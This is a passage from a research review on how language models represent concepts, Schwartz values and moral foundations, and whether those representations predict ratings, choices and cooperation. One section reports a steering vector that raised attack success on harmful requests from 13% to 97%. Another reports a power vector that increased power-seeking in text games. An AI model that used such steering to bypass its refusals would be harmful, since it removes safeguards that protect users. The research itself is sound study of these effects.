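Learning from images may have helped models match people's ratings. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the match improved most on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the differences in improvement between scales, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap with people on taste, even though people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision. So something besides images probably helped too, such as more text or a larger model.

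### Robins and penguins

A model can put robins and penguins in the same category without representing a robin as the more typical bird. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on both category membership and typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

One study clustered each model's embeddings and activations and scored how well the clusters matched people's categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as well as models a hundred times larger. The older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe scored almost as high as recent language models.

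The match with typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues compared the embedding of each item with that of its category, such as "robin" with "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. Most of the correlations were below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, but most models that generate text were below 0.15. These embeddings come from the lookup before the first layer, so they don't include information from context. Activations from the layers that were best at forming categories gave even weaker correlations.

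The models may still contain information about typicality despite the low correlation. Cosine similarity combines every direction in the space, while typicality might vary along only one of them, as size seemed to in LLaMA3-70B. A probe trained on typicality ratings would be a better test for this information. Shani and colleagues did not ask the models which bird was more typical, and a model might answer correctly even if its embeddings matched human ratings poorly.

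"From Tokens to Thoughts" concludes that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Its measure adds the information needed to specify a set of clusters to the average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster, and a lower total counts as more efficient. The models' clusters come from k-means, an algorithm that chooses clusters to make those distances small, but nobody chose the human categories for that purpose. The models' clusters would therefore have an advantage even if people and models organised concepts in much the same way.

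### Newer models and abstract concepts

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used RSA to compare models' ratings of words with people's. Ratings from the newer models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3) all matched people's more closely than GPT-3.5's did, though larger models did not improve equally on every dimension of meaning.

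*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of sentences containing sarcasm, slang and other figurative language with people's ratings. The two correlated fairly well. Under RSA, the correlations were substantially lower, and also lower than those between people.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a much larger difference between models and people. They asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and sorted the responses into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. For each group, they calculated the correlation, across the nouns, between its share of a model's responses and its share of people's responses.

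The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, whereas two groups of people would have had a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about 0.26. All of the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

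The people in this experiment responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. This difference could lower the scores, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave almost the same result. The best model score was 0.37, compared with about 0.92 for people.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words on 14 properties, such as emotion and colour, than they did in the listing task. The best model reached 0.76 on rating, against a human limit of about 0.87. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit when rating and 32% when listing. They could judge how strongly a word related to emotion, but emotion did not come up in their lists as it did in people's.

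### From similar concepts to similar behaviour

A model can arrange concepts much as people do without behaving like a person, so these results don't support a general inference from human-like concepts to human-like behaviour. FastText's word embeddings, for example, place 78% of objects in the categories people use, but they are only a table of numbers and do nothing by themselves.

Shared text can also produce a match. People write about dogs and cats in similar ways because they find them similar, and a model that learns to predict this text will learn much of the same pattern of similarities. The same applies to emotions and moral concepts. Models may also have seen the human ratings in training, since many of the standard collections are public. Xu, Peng and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of their tests with other collections, but those were public too. New ratings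 of new items, collected after a model's training ended, would rule out memorised ratings, though not the influence of ordinary text.

Even when a model's activations match human concepts much better than word embeddings do, the model may not use those activations for the behaviour in question. Du and colleagues compared two tables of distances between 48 objects in open models, one based on odd-one-out answers and the other on activations. In Llama 3.1, the two tables correlated at only 0.55, although each matched people's about equally well (0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations). In Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, the two tables correlated at 0.38, and the answer table matched people's far better than the activation table did (0.70 against 0.42).

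Qwen2-VL's activations came from the part that processes images, before the language model had worked on them, so some difference was likely. Llama's came from its last layer and were averaged over all the tokens of a description, so another layer or token might have predicted its answers better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues likewise caution, about their own results, that language models may not use the concept representations from the naming task when they generate ordinary text.

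A model that matches humans on one task may not match them on another task with the same words, as Chlapanis and colleagues found with ratings and lists. A model's human-like ratings of the word "justice" would have been little help in predicting what it would write about justice.

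## How models represent values and moral categories

A model can represent what people value without acting on it. Suppose a model works as an office assistant and finds that an employee has covered up a friend's mistake. It may represent the cover-up as an act of loyalty, it may rate how acceptable the cover-up is, and it may have to choose whether to report it. The three can come apart. ("Value" here means something people hold to be good or important, not the action value of reinforcement learning, which is an estimate of future reward.)

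### Schwartz's circle and the moral foundations

Most researchers in this area borrow their lists of values from psychology. Shalom Schwartz defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. As *Whose Values?* (2025) recounts, he identified ten of them from a 56-item questionnaire given to 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. He arranged them in a circle, like the colours on a colour wheel, so that neighbouring values have related motives and values on opposite sides conflict:

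| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change.

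Moral Foundations Theory instead divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity; liberty was added later. It predicts that the values that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) form one group, and those that bind people into communities (loyalty, authority and sanctity) form another. Both theories predict which values lie close together, so researchers can check whether a model's activations are arranged the same way.

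### Finding a direction for a value

To find a direction for a value, researchers need texts that express it and texts that don't. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that just asking GPT-4o to write both kinds gave poor results. Of the 25 most frequent words in the texts about security, 22, including "online", "digital" and "financial", were not among the most frequent in the contrasting texts. A classifier trained on these texts would partly detect writing about computers and money.

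They therefore had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each text, in which the character acts on the opposite value but the scene and sentence structure stay as similar as possible. This reduced the 22 words to 8, including "safe" and "peace". A hundred pairs were enough to train a linear classifier, p(value) = σ(w·h + b), as in the work on truth. The value vector v is w scaled to length one.

Adding such a vector to a model's activations while it runs is called steering. Jin and colleagues add the smallest multiple of v that brings the classifier's probability up to a chosen threshold P₀:

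ε = (σ⁻¹(P₀) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

Here σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If w·h + b is −1, w has length 1.5 and the threshold is 0.88, then w·h + b must rise to 2, so ε = (2 + 1)/1.5 = 2.

This formula guarantees only that the classifier will detect the value, so Jin and colleagues also tested what the model wrote. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat for advice on questions such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones. Three people judged that the steered answers prioritized the intended value 79–87% of the time. When a prompt told the model to play someone with that value instead, the figure was 30–43%.

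Steering also lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions in four multiple-choice subjects from 48% to 27%, close to guessing. Adding a separate detector that turns steering off for questions unrelated to values raised the score to 46%. The experiment shows that value vectors can change a model's advice, but it doesn't show that the model's advice depends on them when it isn't steered.

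### Values with and without instructions

A model may express a value without being asked to, or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They gave chat models 26,334 queries from real users, once with no mention of values and once with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers calculated a value vector as the difference between the average activations of the two groups. They call the vector from uninstructed answers intrinsic and the other prompted.

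Whether an uninstructed answer expresses security depends largely on what the user asked, so the intrinsic vectors may partly encode topics. This would fit the study's finding that neurons specific to the intrinsic vector for achievement respond to personal projects and setbacks, even in texts that don't mention achievement.

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value partly overlap. If the prompted vector were (4, 0) and the intrinsic one (3, 1), the intrinsic vector would consist of (3, 0), which lies along the prompted one, and a remainder of (0, 1). Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the full vectors and with the remainders, then measured how much more strongly it endorsed the value. These are the average increases over ten values and five languages:

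| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Remainder of intrinsic | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Remainder of prompted | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The prompted vectors seem to add, in part, a general push to follow instructions. Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. They then added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while prompting it to comply with harmful requests. On one collection of requests, the success rate of these attacks rose from 13% to 97%.

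A push towards agreement could also raise scores for any value on the questionnaire, because each item describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. This may explain why the prompted remainder had a much larger effect than the intrinsic remainder on the questionnaire, but not in free-form answers. If a researcher finds a benevolence vector by telling a model to be benevolent, the vector may contain a mixture of benevolence and obedience.

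The directions that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share match Schwartz's theory more closely. Two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared directions, and the four groups fit the theoretical circle with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. The directions in which the vectors differ show no such circle. *Steering Geometry* (2026) also reports a circular arrangement, for 20 values mapped with a method called t-SNE. This method keeps neighbours together but can distort longer distances, so its maps are better evidence that similar values lie close together than that conflicting values lie far apart.

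Jin and colleagues found that vectors for values in the same group tended to be similar, but some vectors for conflicting values, such as security and self-direction, were similar too. Perhaps texts that express any value share something, such as purposeful or admirable behaviour, that becomes part of every vector.

### Six probes for six moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured what directions for different moral foundations have in common. The study used three OLMo base models and 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. At every layer, the study trained one probe per foundation on 32 of the 40 pairs to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones.

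The probes were almost always right, though each test had only 16 sentences. In the middle and later layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the six foundations' directions was about 0.26, or an angle of 75 degrees. A cosine near 1 would mean that the model had a single detector for moral content, and a cosine near 0 would mean that the directions were unrelated. The foundations therefore have mostly separate directions with a small common component.

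Six probes for non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average cosine similarity of only 0.013. But only sentiment is closely tied to emotion, so their average could not show whether emotional texts share a component. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the moral probes may share a direction for emotional charge rather than morality.

The study found no evidence of the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. At layer 7, the cosine similarities average 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. A permutation test was not significant at any layer, but it could not have been, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10.

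The most common grouping, found at 10 of 16 layers, instead put care with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. The evidence for this pairing is also weak, since the cosine similarity between the two at layer 7 is 0.23, below average.

The directions also depend on the texts used to find them. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions as differences in averages, once from the study's own sentences and once from 30 published vignettes. Directions for the same moral foundation had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two sets, whereas directions for different foundations averaged about 0.41 within the study's own sentences. Five vignettes per foundation will give noisy directions, but with similarities this low, a care direction from one set of texts can't simply replace one from another.

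Other probes learned to recognise 15 kinds of dilemma, each a conflict between two moral foundations. On average, 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane defined by the directions of its two foundations, at the layer where this share was highest, compared with 4% for pairs of foundations it didn't involve. Reblitz-Richardson interprets much of the remainder as a representation of moral conflict itself, but it could also come from the dilemmas' narrative style or from noise in probes with only 16 training pairs.

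*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used short scenarios to find directions for five moral foundations, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. They report that the models distinguish the foundations in line with the human labels, that base models already have this structure, and that steering along the directions shifts moral judgements.

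For some of their directions, they contrasted one moral foundation with the other four instead of with neutral text, which can hide a component common to all five. If the groups are the same size, the five differences add up to zero and the common component cancels out.

Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations, against the view that moral judgements are all based on perceived harm. But texts about betrayal and cruelty also differ in subject matter, so a model could have separate directions for them even if its moral judgements of both were based on the harm done.

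### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

People call a deed, a sentence and a watch "good" for different reasons. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models also distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value.

The first set of 68 sentences described 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set of 68 kept the grammar correct but added an object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammaticality in the first set had a correlation of only 0.05, and prices in the second set were also unrelated to morality.

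Many models mixed them up. The table shows how closely their ratings of grammar and economic value followed the correct standard, and how closely they followed morality:

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with morality | Economic ratings with prices (log scale) | Economic ratings with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
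| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Moral content affected Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of grammaticality. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. But moral ratings from all six models in the table hardly depended on grammar or price, and they matched people's ratings almost perfectly.

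The evidence on grammar is stronger than the evidence on economic value, because nobody asked people to rate the economic value of the second set. People's ratings might not have followed the price of the watch either, since a donated kidney is arguably worth far more.

Cho and colleagues call this confusion value entanglement, and they also looked for it in the activations of open models. They computed a moral axis as the difference between the average activations for 48 good actions and 48 bad ones. They computed a grammatical axis the same way from correct and incorrect sentences, and a price axis from expensive and cheap objects. In Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of the first 68 sentences on the moral and grammatical axes had a correlation of up to 0.75.

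Positions on the moral and economic axes had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 at layer 17. The model gave higher economic ratings to sentences about good deeds, the opposite of what one would predict from layer 17 alone.

Cho and colleagues also intervened on the moral axis. Ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, had unreliable effects, so they reversed the moral component instead. At the best layer, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved, while ratings of unrelated properties such as animal size did not change. Moral information therefore seems to interfere with economic and grammar ratings. All of these tests use ratings, and the researchers leave to future work how the representations relate to models' choices and agents' behaviour.

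### Professed values and choices

Several studies have compared models' stated values with the actions they favour, using only the models' outputs. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses "probing" to mean giving models a questionnaire, not training a classifier on their activations. Its 206 questions came from the World Values Survey and covered topics such as how important family is. Shen and colleagues scored the answers in three ways: by the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and what the model wrote in ten attempts.

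GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios for each survey question, with one action for each of two opposing answers. In one scenario, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the other either prepares a room or proposes an assisted living facility nearby. The models rated each action separately. A model's survey answers usually had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 with its ratings of the matching actions. The correlation reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models when the scores came from written answers, and some smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one.

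Unreliable measurements may explain part of this weak relationship. The models' survey answers often changed when Shen and colleagues altered the style of the prompt or the labels of the options. The researchers averaged over these variations, but the remaining noise would lower the correlation. For example, if the survey answers and the action ratings each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

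Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had models choose between actions instead of rating them. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote five questions for each, with four possible actions that expressed different Schwartz values. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about their own values. Fifty-five people also answered the questionnaire and a sample of the questions, and 47 of them passed the attention checks.

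The values that models professed correlated at 0.32 with the values they chose, compared with 0.41 for people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, and with ten points a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that models are less consistent than people, or that either group's professed values are related to its choices.

The models' choices were also correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, and at 0.99 with the average human profile. Such close agreement suggests that some of the actions were better advice than others. If so, how often a model chose benevolence may depend more on how good the benevolent options were than on how much weight the model gives to benevolence.

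Huang and colleagues also told four of the models which value to follow. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average when asked to select the action that best fitted the value, and did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who held it. Gemini had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues describe this as resistance to role-play, but a person who values achievement also cares about other things and wouldn't always choose the action that expresses it best.

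Other studies of outputs also report gaps between models' stated values and their behaviour. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that six models' stated values aligned poorly with their actions, and that the gap varied with the value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that models wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

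In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics, everyday requests and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, which is higher the more readily the model chooses it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the models' activations at the end of each task's text.

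On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 when the probe's training data included no tasks on the same topic. The probe's readings also changed with the model's preferences. It normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order reversed when Gemma was prompted to play an evil character. The order did not reverse for a similar probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents only the content of the text. Steering Gemma by adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other could move its chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

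This direction measures how much a model favours a task overall, not whether that preference reflects benevolence or power. Han and colleagues tested vectors for these two values on a benchmark of text adventure games. Adding the power vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and adding the benevolence vector reduced both. Value vectors can therefore change actions as well as ratings, but this doesn't show that an unsteered model's representation of power or benevolence predicts what it will do.

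## Correlational tests of whether concept structure predicts behaviour

Researchers can test whether a representation predicts a model's normal behaviour without intervening on the model. They measure its activations and its behaviour separately, then check whether the two correlate, either across many concepts within one model or across many models.

### Word choices and activations in the same model

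In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) made both measurements in eight instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks from psychology.

In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue word and 16 candidates, and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue came up 313 times with different candidates, so that each of the other nouns appeared with it exactly once. In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and wrote five words associated with it, repeating this 126 times per cue. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total.

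Each cue has a row of counts showing how often the model picked each response. Schiekiera and colleagues gave less weight to responses that were common for many cues, then measured the behavioural similarity of two cues as the cosine between their rows. By this measure, "dog" and "wolf" are similar if the model picks much the same words for both, even if it never picks either as a response to the other.

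They also recorded each noun's activations in four contexts: 50 ordinary sentences (averaged), a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. Using RSA on 500,000 pairs of nouns, they compared the similarities between these activations with the behavioural similarities. They then repeated the comparison with three baselines in place of the behaviour: FastText, BERT, and a consensus, which averages how similar two words are in the activations of the other seven models. These are the averages over models and contexts:

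| Source of similarities | Correlation with the model's activations | Overlap in each word's five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' activations | 0.74 | 51% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% |

Other models' activations predicted a model's activations much better than its own choices did. This is partly because every model was given the same prompt. With ordinary sentences, the correlation with the consensus was 0.57, compared with about 0.80 in the other three contexts.

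The layer that best matched forced choice also depended on the context. It was about 30% of the way through the network with the three fixed prompts and about 72% with ordinary sentences. Averaged over layers, the correlation ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions.

A correlation of 0.43 could come entirely from similarities that all language models share. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's choices add anything to the baselines. They split the nouns into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and paired words only within each group, so that no test word appeared in training. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict how similar two words' activations are. On the test words, the three baselines together explained 57% of the variance.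 Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. Forced choice therefore contains a little information about the individual model that the baselines lack.

The eight models differ in their choices enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Given one cue's similarities to 1,000 other words, as measured by forced choice, it identified the model 99.96% of the time. With similarities from free association it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Because forced choice added so little to the regression, much of what makes a model's choices distinctive may have little to do with the similarities between its activations. It could come from habits such as favouring candidates near the start of the list.

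### Why forced choice recovers more

In free association, the models gave only about 22 different words per cue on average. Unrelated cues usually share no responses, so their similarity is zero. If "dog" shares no responses with either "treaty" or "spoon", the task can't show which of the two is further from "dog". In forced choice, the model has to pick two of 16 candidates even when all of them have little to do with the cue, so the task also provides information about unrelated words, which make up most pairs of nouns.

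The nearest-neighbour results support this explanation. Free association was almost as good as forced choice at identifying a word's five nearest neighbours (18% against 20%). With the 200 nearest, the overlap rose to 29% for forced choice but fell for free association.

However, some of the gap may come from the instructions, which call for words that are similar or closely related to the cue in the forced-choice task, but for whatever comes to mind first in free association. Either way, a weak correlation between activations and behaviour can result from the choice of behavioural task. A study that used only free association would have estimated the relationship at 0.18.

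The regression predicts activations from behaviour, which is useful for closed models, where outsiders can see only the answers. One could test the reverse by checking whether a model's own activations predict its choices better than another model's activations do. Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results are correlational and suggest altering activations to see whether the choices change as predicted.

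### Personality traits in 14 models

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared models instead of words. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which give 16 scores for traits and states such as empathic concern, extraversion and loneliness. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student would. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with each other in the model's answers and compared these correlations with those in the students' answers.

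The correlations were stronger in the larger models' answers than among students. Hsu and colleagues tested 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, half of them base and half instruct models, and measured the difference with the slope of a regression line. With a slope of 1.5, for example, two scores that correlate at 0.4 among students correlate at about 0.6 in the model's answers. The slopes ranged from about 0.5 in the smallest instruct models to 1.53 in Qwen 14B Instruct.

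Part of the exaggeration may come from the questionnaires, because unreliable measurements weaken the correlations between students' scores, and a model that had learned the true correlations would seem to exaggerate. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this using whole questionnaires, the slopes of models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. When they corrected all 16 scores separately, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which indicates no exaggeration. They trust the first result more, because some of the 16 scores come from only two questions, too few for a good estimate of reliability.

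To find a direction for each trait, the researchers put a complete set of 114 answers in the prompt. The answers about that trait were all at the maximum in the "high" version and all at the minimum in the "low" version, while the other answers were random. The model then replied to 20 open questions, such as how it spends a weekend, and the researchers averaged its activations over each reply. They used ten random sets of other answers, which gave 200 high and 200 low replies per trait. The direction is the difference between the high and low averages, in which the effects of the random answers should mostly cancel out.

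If loneliness and life satisfaction are negatively correlated among students, a model with human-like geometry should have roughly opposite directions for them. Hsu and colleagues computed the cosine for all 120 pairs of the 16 directions, correlated these cosines with the students' correlations, and tested the result with the Mantel test. The correlation was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. It was close to zero for small models and at most 0.14 for base models of any size.

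Base models can score low even when they contain the relevant information. Probes trained on activations just before each answer recovered much the same pattern of correlations from Llama 8B's base version as from its instruct version. Base models may score lower partly because the method for finding directions relies on the model staying in character while it writes a reply, which they may do less well.

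Across the 14 variants, models with more human-like geometry tended to exaggerate more (r = 0.68, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.87). The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Qwen 14B Base had a slope of 1.28 and a geometry score of 0.13, so a model can exaggerate without human-like geometry on this measure. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the directions produce the answers.

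### Similar models as partners

Representations might also predict how two models behave towards each other. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open models from eight families with each other and with themselves, making 276 pairs. They measured how similar each pair's representations were using CKA on 1,000 short texts, averaging over all combinations of layers.

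The pairs played four games that reward cooperation:

- **Word guessing:** one model chooses a secret word beginning with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word.
- **Public goods:** each model decides how much of $100 to put into a pot, which grows by 30% before the two split it equally. Each dollar contributed returns 65 cents to each player, so it costs the contributor 35 cents but leaves the pair 30 cents better off.
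- **Divide a dollar:** each model demands a share of $1, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than that.
- **Beauty contest:** each model picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come close to two-thirds of the average.

A capable model might do well with any partner. To allow for this, Potter and colleagues fitted the equation

outcome = α + β × similarity + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

where uᵢ and vⱼ capture how well models i and j do in general. β therefore reflects whether models do better with similar partners than with dissimilar ones.

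Higher similarity went with better results in all four games. An increase in similarity from 0 to 1 went with 88% more correct guesses, 35% more money in the public goods game, 30% more in divide-a-dollar and 4.5% higher scores in the beauty contest. The actual similarities ranged from 0.11 to 0.92, and over that range correct guesses rose by 66%.

In four creative tasks, such as composing a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, two models brainstormed together and then each wrote its own version. Pairs of more similar models produced fewer distinct versions in ten attempts, but the quality was not clearly better or worse.

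The relationships remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family or shared a tokenizer, and for their difference in size. They also remained after separately controlling for the gap between the models' scores on a general knowledge test. After controlling for how far apart the two models' choices were, similarity still mattered in the public goods and divide-a-dollar games but not in the beauty contest.

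Training data is a likely common cause. Two models trained on similar text may have similar activations and make the same association between a hint and a word. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B gave itself the hint "puzzle" and correctly guessed "mystery". Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure overlap in training data. Similarity in the first third of the layers was most strongly related to the outcomes, which they take as a sign that a shared understanding of basic word meanings is important.

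Oddly, the lowest similarity score was between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of the same model. CKA can be very sensitive to a few extreme activations, so this score may not reflect a real difference in the two models' concepts. Other versions of CKA gave the same overall trends, but all of them compare whole activations, so the study can't show which concepts two models need to share to cooperate.

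### The limits of comparing models

Correlations across models are usually based on fewer independent observations than there are models. Hsu and colleagues' 14 variants are seven base models and their seven instruct versions, from only two families. A correlation of 0.68 has a p-value of 0.008 if all 14 are independent, but about 0.09 if each base model and its instruct version count as one observation. Potter and colleagues' 276 pairs come from only 23 models. Their equation accounts for each model appearing in many pairs, but not for four of the models being Gemmas.

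Model size can also create a correlation between two things that have no connection. Suppose size correlates at 0.8 with both geometry and exaggeration. The two will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if neither affects the other. A partial correlation removes this effect:

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In this example it is zero. In Hsu and colleagues' data, the partial correlation controlling for the logarithm of size was 0.69, so size doesn't seem to explain the result. Instruction training is a more serious alternative explanation, because instruction-trained models exaggerated more and, among larger models, had more human-like geometry. Controlling for both size and instruction training lowered the correlation to 0.55. With 14 models and two controls, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.06, even if all the models are independent.

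Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can also inflate scores, as it did in the comparison of speech models. Hsu and colleagues chose each model's layer by how well its geometry matched the students' correlations. When they used the layer closest to 60% of the way through each model, Qwen 14B Instruct's score fell from 0.66 to 0.51, though the average change across the 14 variants was only 0.035. They didn't choose layers based on how much a model exaggerated, so the choice would inflate the geometry scores more directly than the correlation between those scores and exaggeration.

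Some studies also adjust a model's representations to fit behaviour before comparing the two. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this approach by using known image models to generate answers and checking which model best fitted those answers. Some models, such as EfficientNet B7, were often not the best fit for their own answers. Fitting had substantially changed the geometry of these models' representations, so a good fit after adjustment is weak evidence about the original representation.

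### Forecasting behaviour that is still unknown

Predicting a behaviour before measuring it is a stronger test than explaining a known one, because researchers can't choose the layer or measure that matches the result. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast whether language models would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to build the forecasts. Features with a causal role in the model's answers gave better forecasts on these inputs than features chosen without regard to their role. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

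Geometry can also forecast how well image models cope with new categories. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained many networks on one set of categories and tested them on others. Networks did worse on new categories if the activations for each familiar category varied in fewer effective dimensions. The researchers then applied this finding to 20 public network designs, each available in an older version and a newer one that was more accurate on familiar categories. When the older version had more effective dimensions and a higher score on a second geometric measure, it did better on new categories. They measured performance by training a new linear classifier on each network's activations, so their forecasts concern what can be decoded from the activations rather than what the original network would do.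 Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report that other geometric measures predict accuracy on corrupted images.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, made forecasts about human values. If developers train a model to be more honest, will it also become more considerate, or less? They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two training methods. Each trained model then had to choose between actions that favoured different values. If a is the original model's average score on a value and a′ is the trained model's, the effect of training is

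G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

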